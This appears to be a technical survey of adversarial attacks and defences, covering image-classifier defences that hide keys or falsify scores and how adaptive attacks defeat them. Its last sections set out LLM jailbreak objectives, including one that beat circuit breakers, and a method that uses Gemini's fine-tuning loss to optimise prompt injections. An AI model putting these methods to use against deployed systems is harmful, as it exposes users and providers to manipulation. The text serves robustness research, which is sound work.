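Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography dating from 1883, holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to adversarial examples, arguing that a defender may keep a small secret but should assume that the attacker knows the method. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) accept this even though they support obfuscated gradients. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, they exclude attackers who know the model but not the defence, because they consider keeping a defence secret unrealistic.

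According to Carlini and colleagues, a legitimate secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and attackers should be unable to extract it by querying the system. Their example of a secret that attackers can extract is a fixed random vector that a defender adds to a network's outputs. An attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected outputs from the observed ones.

A training loss makes a poor secret because replacing it means training a new network, which may be less accurate. The loss can also leave traces in the network's scores, as Tramèr and colleagues noticed when they examined the MMC network's logits.

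There are also few losses to choose from. If an attacker can list a thousand plausible ones, the choice provides about 10 bits of secrecy, compared with 128 or 256 for an ordinary encryption key. The defender could enlarge the list by giving the loss random coefficients, but many of the resulting losses would train poorly or produce similar networks. The attacker also doesn't need to find the exact training loss, as they would an encryption key, because an attack that uses a different loss can still work well.

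*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed a defence in which a secret key determines a random reordering of the image's pixels, and the network trains and runs on the shuffled images. The attacker knows the method, architecture and training data, and can see the network's label for any input, but has neither the key nor access to the shuffled images. Each classifier has its own key, so every self-driving car, for example, would need a separately trained network.

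The table shows error rates on 1,000 test images. The adversarial images seem to come from an ordinary classifier, so the last column measures transfer.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary classifier, attacked | Keyed classifier, unaltered images | Keyed classifier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 3.0% | 8.64% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 92.1% | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 11.5% | 12.12% |
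| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 60.6% | 11.2% | 27.5% |

The 784 pixels of an MNIST image have $784!$ possible orders, so the key is about 6,400 bits long and nobody will guess it. But an attacker can make adversarial examples without the key, because the shuffle and the network together act as a single classifier that takes normal images and returns labels. The attacker can train a substitute on those labels or run a label-only attack. Taran and colleagues allow the attacker to see the labels, but they tested no attack that uses them.

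They also admit that someone who saw the shuffled images could easily discover the key. The defence therefore needs a protected server or chip, and it does not protect against an attacker who has the complete model.

A defender could put the key in the training loss instead, as Saito and Roy did with their codewords. For example, the developer of an MMC network could rotate all the centres by a secret random amount before training. But the network can rotate its features to match. Every distance between features and centres then stays the same, and so does every prediction. The network therefore has the same adversarial examples as before, despite the vast number of possible rotations.

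### How keyed defences have fared

Later designs shuffle pixels within small blocks, which preserves more of the image's structure. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) uses the same key for every block and counts $n!$ possible keys for a block of $n$ pixels. A 4 by 4 block therefore has a key of about 44 bits, much shorter than the key for a whole image.

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tested a defence of this type against attackers who guess the key. One attack ran PGD with 30 guessed keys, and another trained a substitute model with the attacker's own key. The paper reports that the defence remained robust.

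Later work contradicted that conclusion. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) acknowledge that careful adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier design. On ImageNet, the earlier design had 66.95% accuracy against adversarial images made with an ordinary network, but 10.06% against those made with a network trained with a guessed key. The guessed key was wrong, but a network trained on differently shuffled images was similar enough to the target for the attack to work.

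MaungMaung and colleagues start from a public network instead and retrain only its first and last layers on shuffled images. Their version was 64.74% accurate under attacks computed on the public network and 70.65% accurate under attacks computed with a guessed key. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.15% to 71.98%. A variant holds five keys and picks one at random for each query. An attacker who built a similar five-key model and averaged over its random choices fooled this variant on 14.77% of the images it had classified correctly.

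These results look much better, but the attacker's models were never trained on the target's answers, and MaungMaung and colleagues say that the defence needs further testing against adaptive attacks. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) uses a more complex keyed transformation, but it is also unclear how well this would withstand adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, its classifier kept over 83% accuracy against Square Attack run on any one substitute, but accuracy fell to just over 75% when the attacker combined ten substitutes.

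A large number of possible keys doesn't guarantee secrecy in neighbouring fields either. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) protects a network's weights against tampering by secretly reordering its channels. A layer with 64 channels has over $10^{89}$ possible orders, but the paper doesn't claim cryptographic secrecy, because statistics about the channels may roughly reveal which channel is which.

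### Fresh randomness and shared weaknesses

A secret that changes with every query is harder to learn than a fixed one. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) studies attackers who infer information from a chip's power consumption. Its defence disturbed their measurements according to a fixed, public rule. When the attacker retrained on disturbed data, the accuracy of one attack model recovered from 45.5% to 56.5%. The paper calls this kind of rule obfuscation and says that a new secret pattern for each use should resist attack better.

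Carlini and colleagues also accept that a defence may keep fresh randomness secret. But an attacker doesn't need to predict each of an image classifier's random choices if one image fools it under most of them. Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing and padding this way.

The same problem arises when a defender secretly picks one of several known defences. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. They created adversarial images by attacking a system with one purifier, using a budget of 4/255, then tested them on eight other purifiers, ranging from simple blurring to image-generating diffusion models. The images fooled the classifier between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time, averaging 79.5%. PGD that didn't account for the purifiers succeeded only 16.5%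 of the time.

Knowing that the target used a purifier helped the attacker greatly, but knowing which one did not. A secret choice among eight purifiers adds only 3 bits for the attacker to guess, and Wang and colleagues warn that switching between them at random may fail for the same reason. The attacker's choice of stand-in did matter, since images made using a simple averaging filter as the stand-in fooled one of the diffusion purifiers only 7.4% of the time. The attacker's system also contained the same classifier as the target, which makes transfer easier than it would be for a complete outsider.

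Attacks transferred much less often between adversarially trained classifiers, with an average success rate of 5.8%. Secrecy doesn't explain that resistance, because when Wang and colleagues ran PGD using the weights of the same four classifiers, it still succeeded on only 14.2% to 42.0% of images.

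## Does it help to falsify the scores from which an attacker computes the loss?

A company that runs its classifier on a server can hide the weights, but many such services return a score for every class, and an attacker can compute a loss from those scores. Several defences therefore falsify the scores without changing the predicted label, so that most users notice little while the attacker optimises a misleading loss.

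Because the labels stay the same, so do the adversarial examples. Falsified scores can only make those examples harder to find.

### Searching with scores alone

An attacker who sees scores but not weights can estimate the gradient from queries, much as SPSA does, and then run PGD as usual. A common estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\mu u_i)-L(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

where each $u_i$ is a pattern of random noise and $\mu$ is a small number. Each PGD step takes $n+1$ queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service that returned at most ten classes per query. According to *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019), an attack of this kind on the service took about 20,000 queries for one image.

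Random search is often much cheaper. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, repeatedly pick a random direction and either add it to the image or subtract it. Square Attack, the score-based part of AutoAttack, chooses its changes to suit neural networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use this procedure:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full perturbation budget.
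2. Pick a square at a random position and choose again, for each colour, whether to raise or lower the whole square.
3. Query the model, and keep the new square if the margin has fallen.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the model makes a mistake.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels on ImageNet. With a budget of 0.05, the attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every test image that the network had classified correctly. It needed 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. Against VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. Squares work well because each filter in these networks processes a small square patch. When the attack changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, the average on ResNet-50 rose to 339 queries.

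Square Attack also succeeds against many defences that mask gradients. One run cut the accuracy of the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing to 2.6%, lower than PGD had brought it with 10,000 starts.

At each step, the attack uses the scores only to check whether the new margin is lower than the best one so far. Dividing every margin by ten would not change the result. To change it, a defender has to reorder the margins so that an image closer to misclassification appears farther away.

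### Reversing the order of the margins

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, divide the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverse the order within each interval. Their defence, AAA, measures the margin $m$ as the highest logit minus the second highest, because the defender doesn't know the true class. The midpoint of the interval that contains $m$ is

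$$c = \tau\big(\lfloor m/\tau \rfloor + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. AAA has two versions, which display different margins to the user:

$$\text{linear: } c - \alpha(m-c) \qquad \text{sine: } m - \alpha\tau \sin\!\Big(\pi\big(1-\tfrac{2(m-c)}{\tau}\big)\Big)$$

Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 6. They set $\alpha$ to 1 in the linear version and 0.7 in the sine version. The table shows the results for margins between 0 and 6.

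| True margin | Displayed by AAA-linear | Displayed by AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

Suppose an attack starts at a true margin of 5.5. Under AAA-linear, every small reduction in the true margin raises the displayed margin, so progress looks like failure to the attacker. Under AAA-sine, the displayed margin falls until the true margin is about 4.3, then starts to rise. The attack gets stuck there unless a single change is large enough to carry it past the rise.

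AAA adjusts the logits in 100 small optimisation steps to produce the chosen margin. The same steps move the top class's probability towards a calibrated value, one that matches how often such predictions are correct. An attacker can compute a cross-entropy loss from this probability instead of using the margin. When Chen and colleagues combined AAA with an adversarially trained network, the two losses left nearly the same accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack (82.57% with cross-entropy and 82.92% with the margin).

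Chen and colleagues tested AAA-linear on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. They reported 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 queries, compared with 0.09% without a defence and 67.44% with adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall, and calibration error dropped from 3.52% to 2.46%. They acknowledge that AAA does nothing against white-box attacks, and that testing it with AutoAttack would overstate its robust accuracy.

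An attacker who knows about AAA-linear can raise the displayed margin instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, and accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. With AAA-sine, accuracy was still 76.41%, which they took as evidence that it confuses adaptive attackers too. But an attacker limited to 100 queries has little chance to discover that a direction has stopped working and try another.

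### Alternating the direction

In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) gave the attacker 2,500 queries. The attack alternates between lowering and raising the displayed margin, switching direction after 23 failed attempts in a row. Under AAA-sine, lowering the displayed margin takes the true margin from 5.5 to about 4.3. Raising it can then take the true margin down to about 1.7, and lowering it again makes the model misclassify the input. But raising the displayed margin can also move the true margin back up, so a successful search may need many reversals.

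The table shows accuracy for RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, with a budget of 0.05. Fu and colleagues used 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly. Their own defence, DLD, is in the last column. The input-noise defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every image.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Input noise | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
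| Standard | 3.1% | 53.8% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Alternating direction | 6.9% | 58.2% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Accepting worse images half the time | 32.4% | 56.3% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 58.4% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

Alternating the direction removed most of AAA-linear's protection and about a third of AAA-sine's. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested the same tactic on CIFAR-10 and called it the Pendulum attack. With up to 10,000 queries per image, it raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.80% to 81.42%. The average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946, so AAA-sine still slowed the attack.

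### A margin with two branches

The Dashed Line Defense (DLD) aims to trap an attack that moves in either direction. For a true margin $m$, let $b = \tau\lfloor m/\tau\rfloor$ be the lower end of its interval and $r = m - b$ the distance above that end. DLD displays one of two values:

$$\text{high: } b + h\tau + (1-h)r \qquad \text{low: } b + h\tau - hr$$

By default, $\tau$ is 6 and $h$ is 0.3. DLD divides the interval into bands 0.12 wide and alternates between the high and low formulas from one band to the next.

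As an image gets closer to misclassification, the displayed margin falls under the high formula and rises under the low one. If an attack that lowers the displayed margin accepts an image under the low formula, it then rejects every image in the same interval with a smaller true margin, because those images have higher displayed margins. An attack that raises the displayed margin gets stuck under the high formula in the same way.

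Fu and colleagues prove a limit on how often the standard attack can succeed against a version of DLD that chooses the branch at random. If the high branch has probability $q$ and no step changes the true margin by more than $s$, the chance of success is at most

$$q^{\lfloor (\tau - s)/s \rfloor}$$

even with unlimited queries. With $q = 0.5$ and $s = 0.5$, that is about 1 in 2,000. The proof assumes that the true margin starts at $\tau$ or more. In the RegNet-Y experiment, the standard attack fooled the random version on 23.1% of images, so these conditions often fail in practice. Square Attack's stripes change the whole image at once, and its early squares are large.

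Fu and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat the random version by repeating a query until both values have appeared, then using the higher one. They calculate that this takes five queries on average when both branches are equally likely. The correct figure is three, because after the first answer the other value takes two more queries on average to appear. They recommend the fixed version instead, which always gives the same answer for the same image.

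DLD's worst result on RegNet-Y was 66.3%, under simulated annealing. This is a weak test, because the undefended network still scored 61.5% under the same attack. Simulated annealing accepts an image whose displayed margin is higher by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% per step. At the start, it accepts an increase of 5 about 82% of the time, so much of the search is close to a random walk. DLD's advantage over no defence was also small on the other two networks that Fu and colleagues tested, at less than four percentage points.

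A stronger attack follows from the published formulas. For a true margin of 8, the interval starts at 6 and $r$ is 2, so DLD displays either $6 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 9.2$ or $6 + 1.8 - 0.6 = 7.2$. In this interval, the high branch never displays less than 7.8 and the low branch never displays more. The displayed value therefore identifies the branch, and an attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can solve for $r$:

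$$\frac{9.2-7.8}{0.7} = 2 \qquad \frac{7.8-7.2}{0.3} = 2$$

Both give a true margin of 8. The same calculation works in every interval, because the displayed margin is always in the same interval as the true one. The attacker doesn't need to know where the bands lie, and could run ordinary Square Attack on the recovered margins without extra queries per step. This also works against the random version, so the attacker doesn't need to repeat queries.

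An attacker who doesn't know $\tau$ and $h$ could probably estimate them. When a tiny change to the image switches the branch, the displayed margin jumps by almost exactly $r$, and the slopes of the two branches reveal $h$. No outside group appears to have published a test of this attack. Rounding could prevent the attack, since a service that reports probabilities to two decimal places would show 1.00 for the top class whether the displayed margin was 7.2 or 9.2.

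AAA-linear is just as easy to reverse in principle, because applying its formula to the displayed margin gives back the true margin. In practice the result would be approximate, since AAA also adjusts the scores for calibration. AAA-sine hides more. True margins of about 0.6, 3 and 5.4 all produce a displayed margin of 3, so neither an attacker nor an ordinary user can work out which one is correct from the formula alone.

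### Turning the gradient away

AAA and DLD choose the displayed margin from the true margin alone. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also use the network's derivatives at the image. If $f$ is the gap between the two highest true probabilities and $\tilde f$ the gap between the two highest displayed ones, their Gradient Confusion Defense looks for displayed probabilities $\tilde p$ that solve

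$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \big\langle \nabla_x f,\ \nabla_x \tilde f \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p - \tilde p\|_1 \le 0.5$$

The inner product is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, which would send an attacker the wrong way. The constraint limits how much the probabilities can change in total, and a final correction keeps the predicted class the same.

The defender can't solve this problem exactly, because $\nabla_x \tilde f$ depends on how the displayed probabilities would change if the image changed. Javeri and colleagues assume that the logits behind the displayed probabilities respond to the pixels in nearly the same way as the true logits. They justify this by noting that the displayed and true probabilities differ only slightly. But two functions can have similar values and very different slopes, as AAA demonstrates.

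They offer two theorems in support. Both consider a defender who answers a share $q$ of queries honestly and falsifies the rest. For attacks that estimate gradients, the first theorem implies that after $T$ steps

$$\text{average of } \|\nabla f\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{C(q)}{q\sqrt{T}} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,\text{average of } \langle \nabla f, \nabla \tilde f\rangle$$

where $C(q)$ is a constant for each $q$ and the gradients are those of slightly smoothed functions. A low average means that the attacker has nearly finished optimising. If the inner product is negative, the right side gets larger, which Javeri and colleagues interpret as a slower attack. But this is an upper bound, and raising an upper bound doesn't force the quantity below it to rise. Only a lower bound could show that an attacker needs more queries. The defence they actually use falsifies every answer, so $q$ is zero and this form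 of the bound no longer applies.

The theorem about random search is more useful. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the true and displayed gradients. If the defence falsifies every answer, a random step leads the attacker to a wrong decision with probability at least $\theta/180°$, minus a correction that grows with the step size. When $\theta$ is 90° and the steps are tiny, the attacker's decisions are no better than chance.

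Javeri and colleagues measured smaller angles than that. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average was 25 to 28 degrees. On ten ImageNet images, it ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. For very small steps, an angle of 28 degrees implies wrong decisions about 16% of the time, and an angle of 50 degrees about 28%. At any angle below 90 degrees, a small enough step down the displayed loss's gradient also lowers the true loss. The inner product is then positive, so the first theorem's argument for a slower attack doesn't apply.

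The defence reduced the attack's success rate in their experiments, which allowed 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded 99.38% of the time without a defence, 43.41% with AAA-sine and 30.71% with Gradient Confusion. On ViT-B/16, an attention-based ImageNet network, the rates were 97.90%, 26.74% and 33.83% respectively, so AAA-sine did better.

Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. One averaged ten answers at each step and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other, the Pendulum attack, succeeded on 30.12%. Both did worse than the standard attack, which succeeded on 33.83%, so neither was a serious test of the defence. Averaging could not have helped, because the defence has no randomness and returns the same answer each time. If the repeated queries counted towards the limit, the averaging attack had only about 100 steps instead of 1,000.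 A better test would use the published algorithm to recover the true probabilities from the displayed ones, or train a model to do so.

This protection makes the scores that users receive less accurate. On ImageNet, the probabilities changed by a total of 0.58 on average, twice as much as with AAA. This total exceeds the nominal limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the probabilities after solving the optimisation problem. Computing the derivatives also makes each answer about 15% slower.

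### Adding noise to the answers

Other defences add random noise to the image, the network's internal features or the logits, so the attacker sometimes keeps a bad change or rejects a good one. The noise can also change the predicted label. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to CIFAR-10 images lowered one network's accuracy by 3.44 percentage points.

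An attacker can reduce the noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers, as in EOT. If the noise is independent between queries, averaging four answers halves its typical size and averaging 100 reduces it to a tenth. Random noise therefore multiplies the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't prevent it.

Dashtbani and colleagues proposed random logit scaling, a defence that multiplies all the logits by a random number at each query without changing the predicted label. The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.05, depending on how many answers it averaged at each step.

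| Defence | 1 answer | 10 answers | 25 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image (0.01) | 56.76% | 82.70% | 96.97% | 83.69% |
| Noise on the logits | 56.51% | 69.91% | 87.18% | 84.36% |
| Noise on the features | 58.90% | 71.59% | 84.89% | 83.85% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 55.48% | 62.45% | 74.07% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 42.53% | 75.73% | 73.24% |

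The last two columns come from a separate run with fewer images. Averaging 100 answers often worked worse than averaging 25, probably because it left fewer queries for the search.

Random scaling misleads the search because one misleadingly small margin can block all later progress. Suppose an image has a true margin of 2 and the multiplier happens to be 0.5, so the attacker sees a margin of 1. If a better image with a true margin of 1.5 then gets a multiplier of 5, the attacker sees 7.5 and rejects it. This explains why additional queries hardly help an attack that doesn't average. Dashtbani and colleagues found that its success rate rose by only about two points between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, and concluded that the defence provides "genuine robustness". But the same attack fooled the undefended network on every image, and all of those adversarial examples still work against the defended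 network because random scaling leaves the labels unchanged.

The attacker can also cancel the multiplier by using DLR as the attack loss, because DLR doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. In the setting that Dashtbani and colleagues consider, the service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker could compute DLR from a single answer, without any randomness. If the service returned probabilities instead, their logarithms would give the same DLR, unless a large multiplier rounded some of the probabilities to zero. This attack follows from the two formulas. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging as their adaptive attack, which takes many queries to remove the randomness that DLR should remove in one.

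### Attacks that ignore the scores

A label-only attack avoids falsified scores. The attacker can take random steps, as in the Boundary Attack, or use labels to construct a new loss, which is the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction. To measure it, the attacker finds a misclassified image in that direction and repeatedly tests the midpoint between the last correctly classified image and the last misclassified one. Ten such queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two starting images. The distance to the boundary changes gradually with the direction, so the attacker can search for a direction that shortens it.

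AAA, DLD, Gradient Confusion and random scaling are all designed to keep the predicted label, so they have no effect on attacks that use only the label. Anyone who receives falsified scores also receives the label, so a service that falsifies its scores can never be harder to attack than the same service returning only labels.

The number of queries a label-only attack needs then limits what falsification can achieve. Chen and colleagues compared Square Attack with RamBoAttack, a label-only method, on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy after 2,500 queries, with perturbation budgets measured as Euclidean distances instead of limits on each pixel.

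| Budget | Square Attack, no defence | Square Attack, AAA-linear | Label-only attack, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.22% | 90.01% | 94.74% |
| 2.0 | 0.02% | 72.99% | 69.50% |
| 2.5 | 0.01% | 63.46% | 10.38% |

The label-only attack was almost useless after 2,500 queries at the smallest of these budgets, but at the largest it fooled the network on most images, and AAA would not have prevented that. Chen and colleagues say that label-only attacks need thousands of queries where score-based attacks need dozens, though NIST's estimate for recent label-only methods is lower. The number of queries needed depends heavily on the perturbation budget and on how many failures the attacker can tolerate.

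### What is a higher query cost worth?

Slowing an attack helps if something stops the attacker before the attack succeeds. A service can limit the number of queries per user, or look for long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely send. Fu and colleagues note that such monitoring forces attackers to use fewer queries.

A query limit alone may not be enough against Square Attack. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 100 queries reduced the accuracy of the undefended CIFAR-10 network to 39.38%, compared with 78.34% for the network with AAA-sine. An attacker who reverses direction only after 23 failures can do so at most four times in 100 queries, so a strict limit and AAA-sine strengthen each other. The limit would add much less protection to DLD or random scaling if an attacker can recover the true margin, or an equally good loss, from each answer.

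Returning only the label is simpler than falsifying the scores and gives the attacker less information. Falsification makes sense mainly when users need some indication of confidence but can accept an imprecise one. AAA has an advantage over random scaling here because it improved calibration in most of its designers' tests, whereas random scaling made it worse.

How much a delay helps also depends on how many adversarial images the attacker needs. The Pendulum attack uses 2,946 queries on average, which would take about a month at 100 queries a day. That might deter someone who needs a thousand different images, but not someone who needs one. With 30 accounts, an attacker could make that one image in a day. An attacker can also use the queries to train a substitute model, as Papernot and colleagues did, and then produce any number of adversarial images without sending another query.

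## Does withholding loss information protect large language models?

A company that serves a language model over the internet can keep the weights private and return only text. An attacker then cannot directly compute the loss that most automated attacks on these models are designed to lower.

### The loss on a chosen output

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far. The attacker chooses an output $y$ of $m$ tokens and looks for a prompt that lowers its negative log-probability:

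$$L(x) = -\ln P(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The loss for a targeted attack is the cross-entropy of the target output $y$, summed over its tokens. If $y$ has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. A developer who trains a model to produce $y$ minimises the same function over the weights. The training loss on an example the attacker chooses is therefore the attack loss, which is not generally true of the image classifiers in earlier sections.

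The gradient of this loss only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a token. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient describes how the loss responds to tiny changes in those numbers. But an attacker has to swap one token for another, whose numbers may be very different. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used white-box attack, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then computes the actual loss for a sample of them. Loss values without gradients can still guide a search, as in score-based attacks on classifiers.

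### Better objectives than a fixed text

Attackers who want a model to answer a harmful request often choose an opening for its reply in which it agrees to help. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) explains that the model predicts each token from the ones before it, so once it has agreed, it tends to go on to answer.

A low loss on that opening doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Suppose one prompt gives the opening a probability of 90%, but the model then refuses. Another prompt gives it a probability of 1%, but leads to a harmful answer in different words 60% of the time. The losses are 0.11 and 4.6, so an attacker who ranks prompts by loss picks the first prompt, which doesn't work. The loss is inconsistent with the attacker's goal, as cross-entropy can be for a classifier.

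Geisler and Wollschläger (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced the fixed text with an objective based on the model's own responses. In general form, such an objective is

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

where $R(y)$ is a score for how harmful response $y$ is. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, estimates the gradient from sampled responses and gives more weight to those with high scores. The attack therefore pursues whatever harmful answers the model is most inclined to give.

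This objective doubled the attack success rate on Llama 3. Against circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal computations when it begins to produce harmful output, the success rate rose from 2% to 50%. Much of the apparent robustness had depended on attacks using the fixed-text loss, just as the MMC network had seemed robust when attacks used cross-entropy.

*NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) also avoids a fixed target text. It alternates between finding a response that a scoring model rates as likely to be unsafe and finding a prompt that produces that response. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) tests an objective based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its output. This objective produced harmful answers close to the model's usual style, whereas the fixed-text objective often made the model repeat the target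 word for word. However, the fixed-text objective's answers tended to score higher for harm.

### What providers reveal

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can compute any of these losses on it. For closed models, customers can get loss information from the log-probabilities of output tokens, or from a fine-tuning service, which trains a copy of the model on their examples and reports the training loss.

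According to *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), Cohere returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and some providers returned none. A short list often omits the token the attacker wants. Earlier attacks worked around this by using a setting that makes chosen tokens more likely, and the affected providers then restricted what they returned.

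Access has since narrowed further. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability option from any request in which a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* who turned reasoning off in earlier models usually got the chosen token's log-probability, but requests for the log-probabilities of alternative tokens often failed.

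Reasoning would make the loss harder to measure even if a provider returned log-probabilities for the answer. The probability of an answer $y$ is an average over every chain of reasoning $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

A single response reveals at most the last factor, for one chain of reasoning. The attacker would need many responses to estimate the total.

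Google first expanded access to log-probabilities and then withdrew it. A 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* offered them for up to five candidates per token. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented the feature as a way to build more reliable applications. In 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer Gemini models no longer returned log-probabilities, and a reply said this was intended for all 3.X models. The Japanese edition of the parameters page, Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, no longer lists the option. Neither the reply nor OpenAI's notices give a reason, so these changes may be unrelated to adversarial attacks.

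### Recovering the loss from a fine-tuning service

Labunets and colleagues showed that a provider can reveal the loss even when it withholds log-probabilities. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or code file that a model reads on a user's behalf.

Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini accepted pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and reported the loss at each training step. Customers could set the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. If the rate is close to zero, the weights hardly change, so the reported loss is close to the original model's. When the input contains a prompt injection and the desired output is the one the attacker wants, this loss approximates the withheld attack loss.

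The researchers took 40 hand-written injections from Meta's PurpleLlama security benchmark. They left the instruction in each one unchanged and searched for 20 tokens to put before it and 20 to put after it. In each of 45 rounds, they used the reported losses to choose among candidates, then tested the result on the model itself. They kept the version that succeeded most often.

GPT-4o judged the responses using stricter questions than the benchmark's own. One original question checked only whether the response contained "10", so a response that warned the user about an instruction to answer "10" would have counted as a successful attack. Under the stricter rule, an attack failed if the response revealed the injection.

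One comparison used the original injections without added tokens. The other ran the same search but replaced every reported loss with a random number.

### How closely the reported values tracked the loss

Google did not document how it calculated the training loss. Labunets and colleagues compared it with average log-probabilities from Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses, assuming that both services ran the same model. The results fitted a simple formula:

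$$\text{reported loss} \approx K(x) - \ln P(y \mid x)$$

The unknown term $K(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the output. When the prompt asked the model to repeat "quick brown fox", the reported loss was 16.1 for the correct answer and 41.7 for the same answer with "quick" replaced by another word. A model should be almost certain of the correct answer, so most of the 16.1 is probably $K(x)$.

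The term $K(x)$ complicates the attack, because the attacker keeps the output fixed and changes the prompt. Short outputs are harder for the attacker, but when the output is long, differences in its log-probability outweigh differences in $K(x)$. Over ten open-ended questions, the correlation between the reported and true values approached 1 as the outputs grew longer.

To test short outputs, the researchers took three quiz questions and made ten versions of each by adding a random token. They picked the version with the lowest reported loss, checked its rank by true log-probability, and repeated this 100 times with new tokens. The chosen version was usually among the best few, but not always the best. The service also shuffled the order of the losses, and the researchers' method for restoring it misplaced 7% to 8% of them, which added a little more noise.

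### How much the loss helped

The table shows attack success rates on the model used in the search and on other Gemini models.

| Search used | Tested on | Original injection | Random numbers | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |
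| 1.0 Pro | 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
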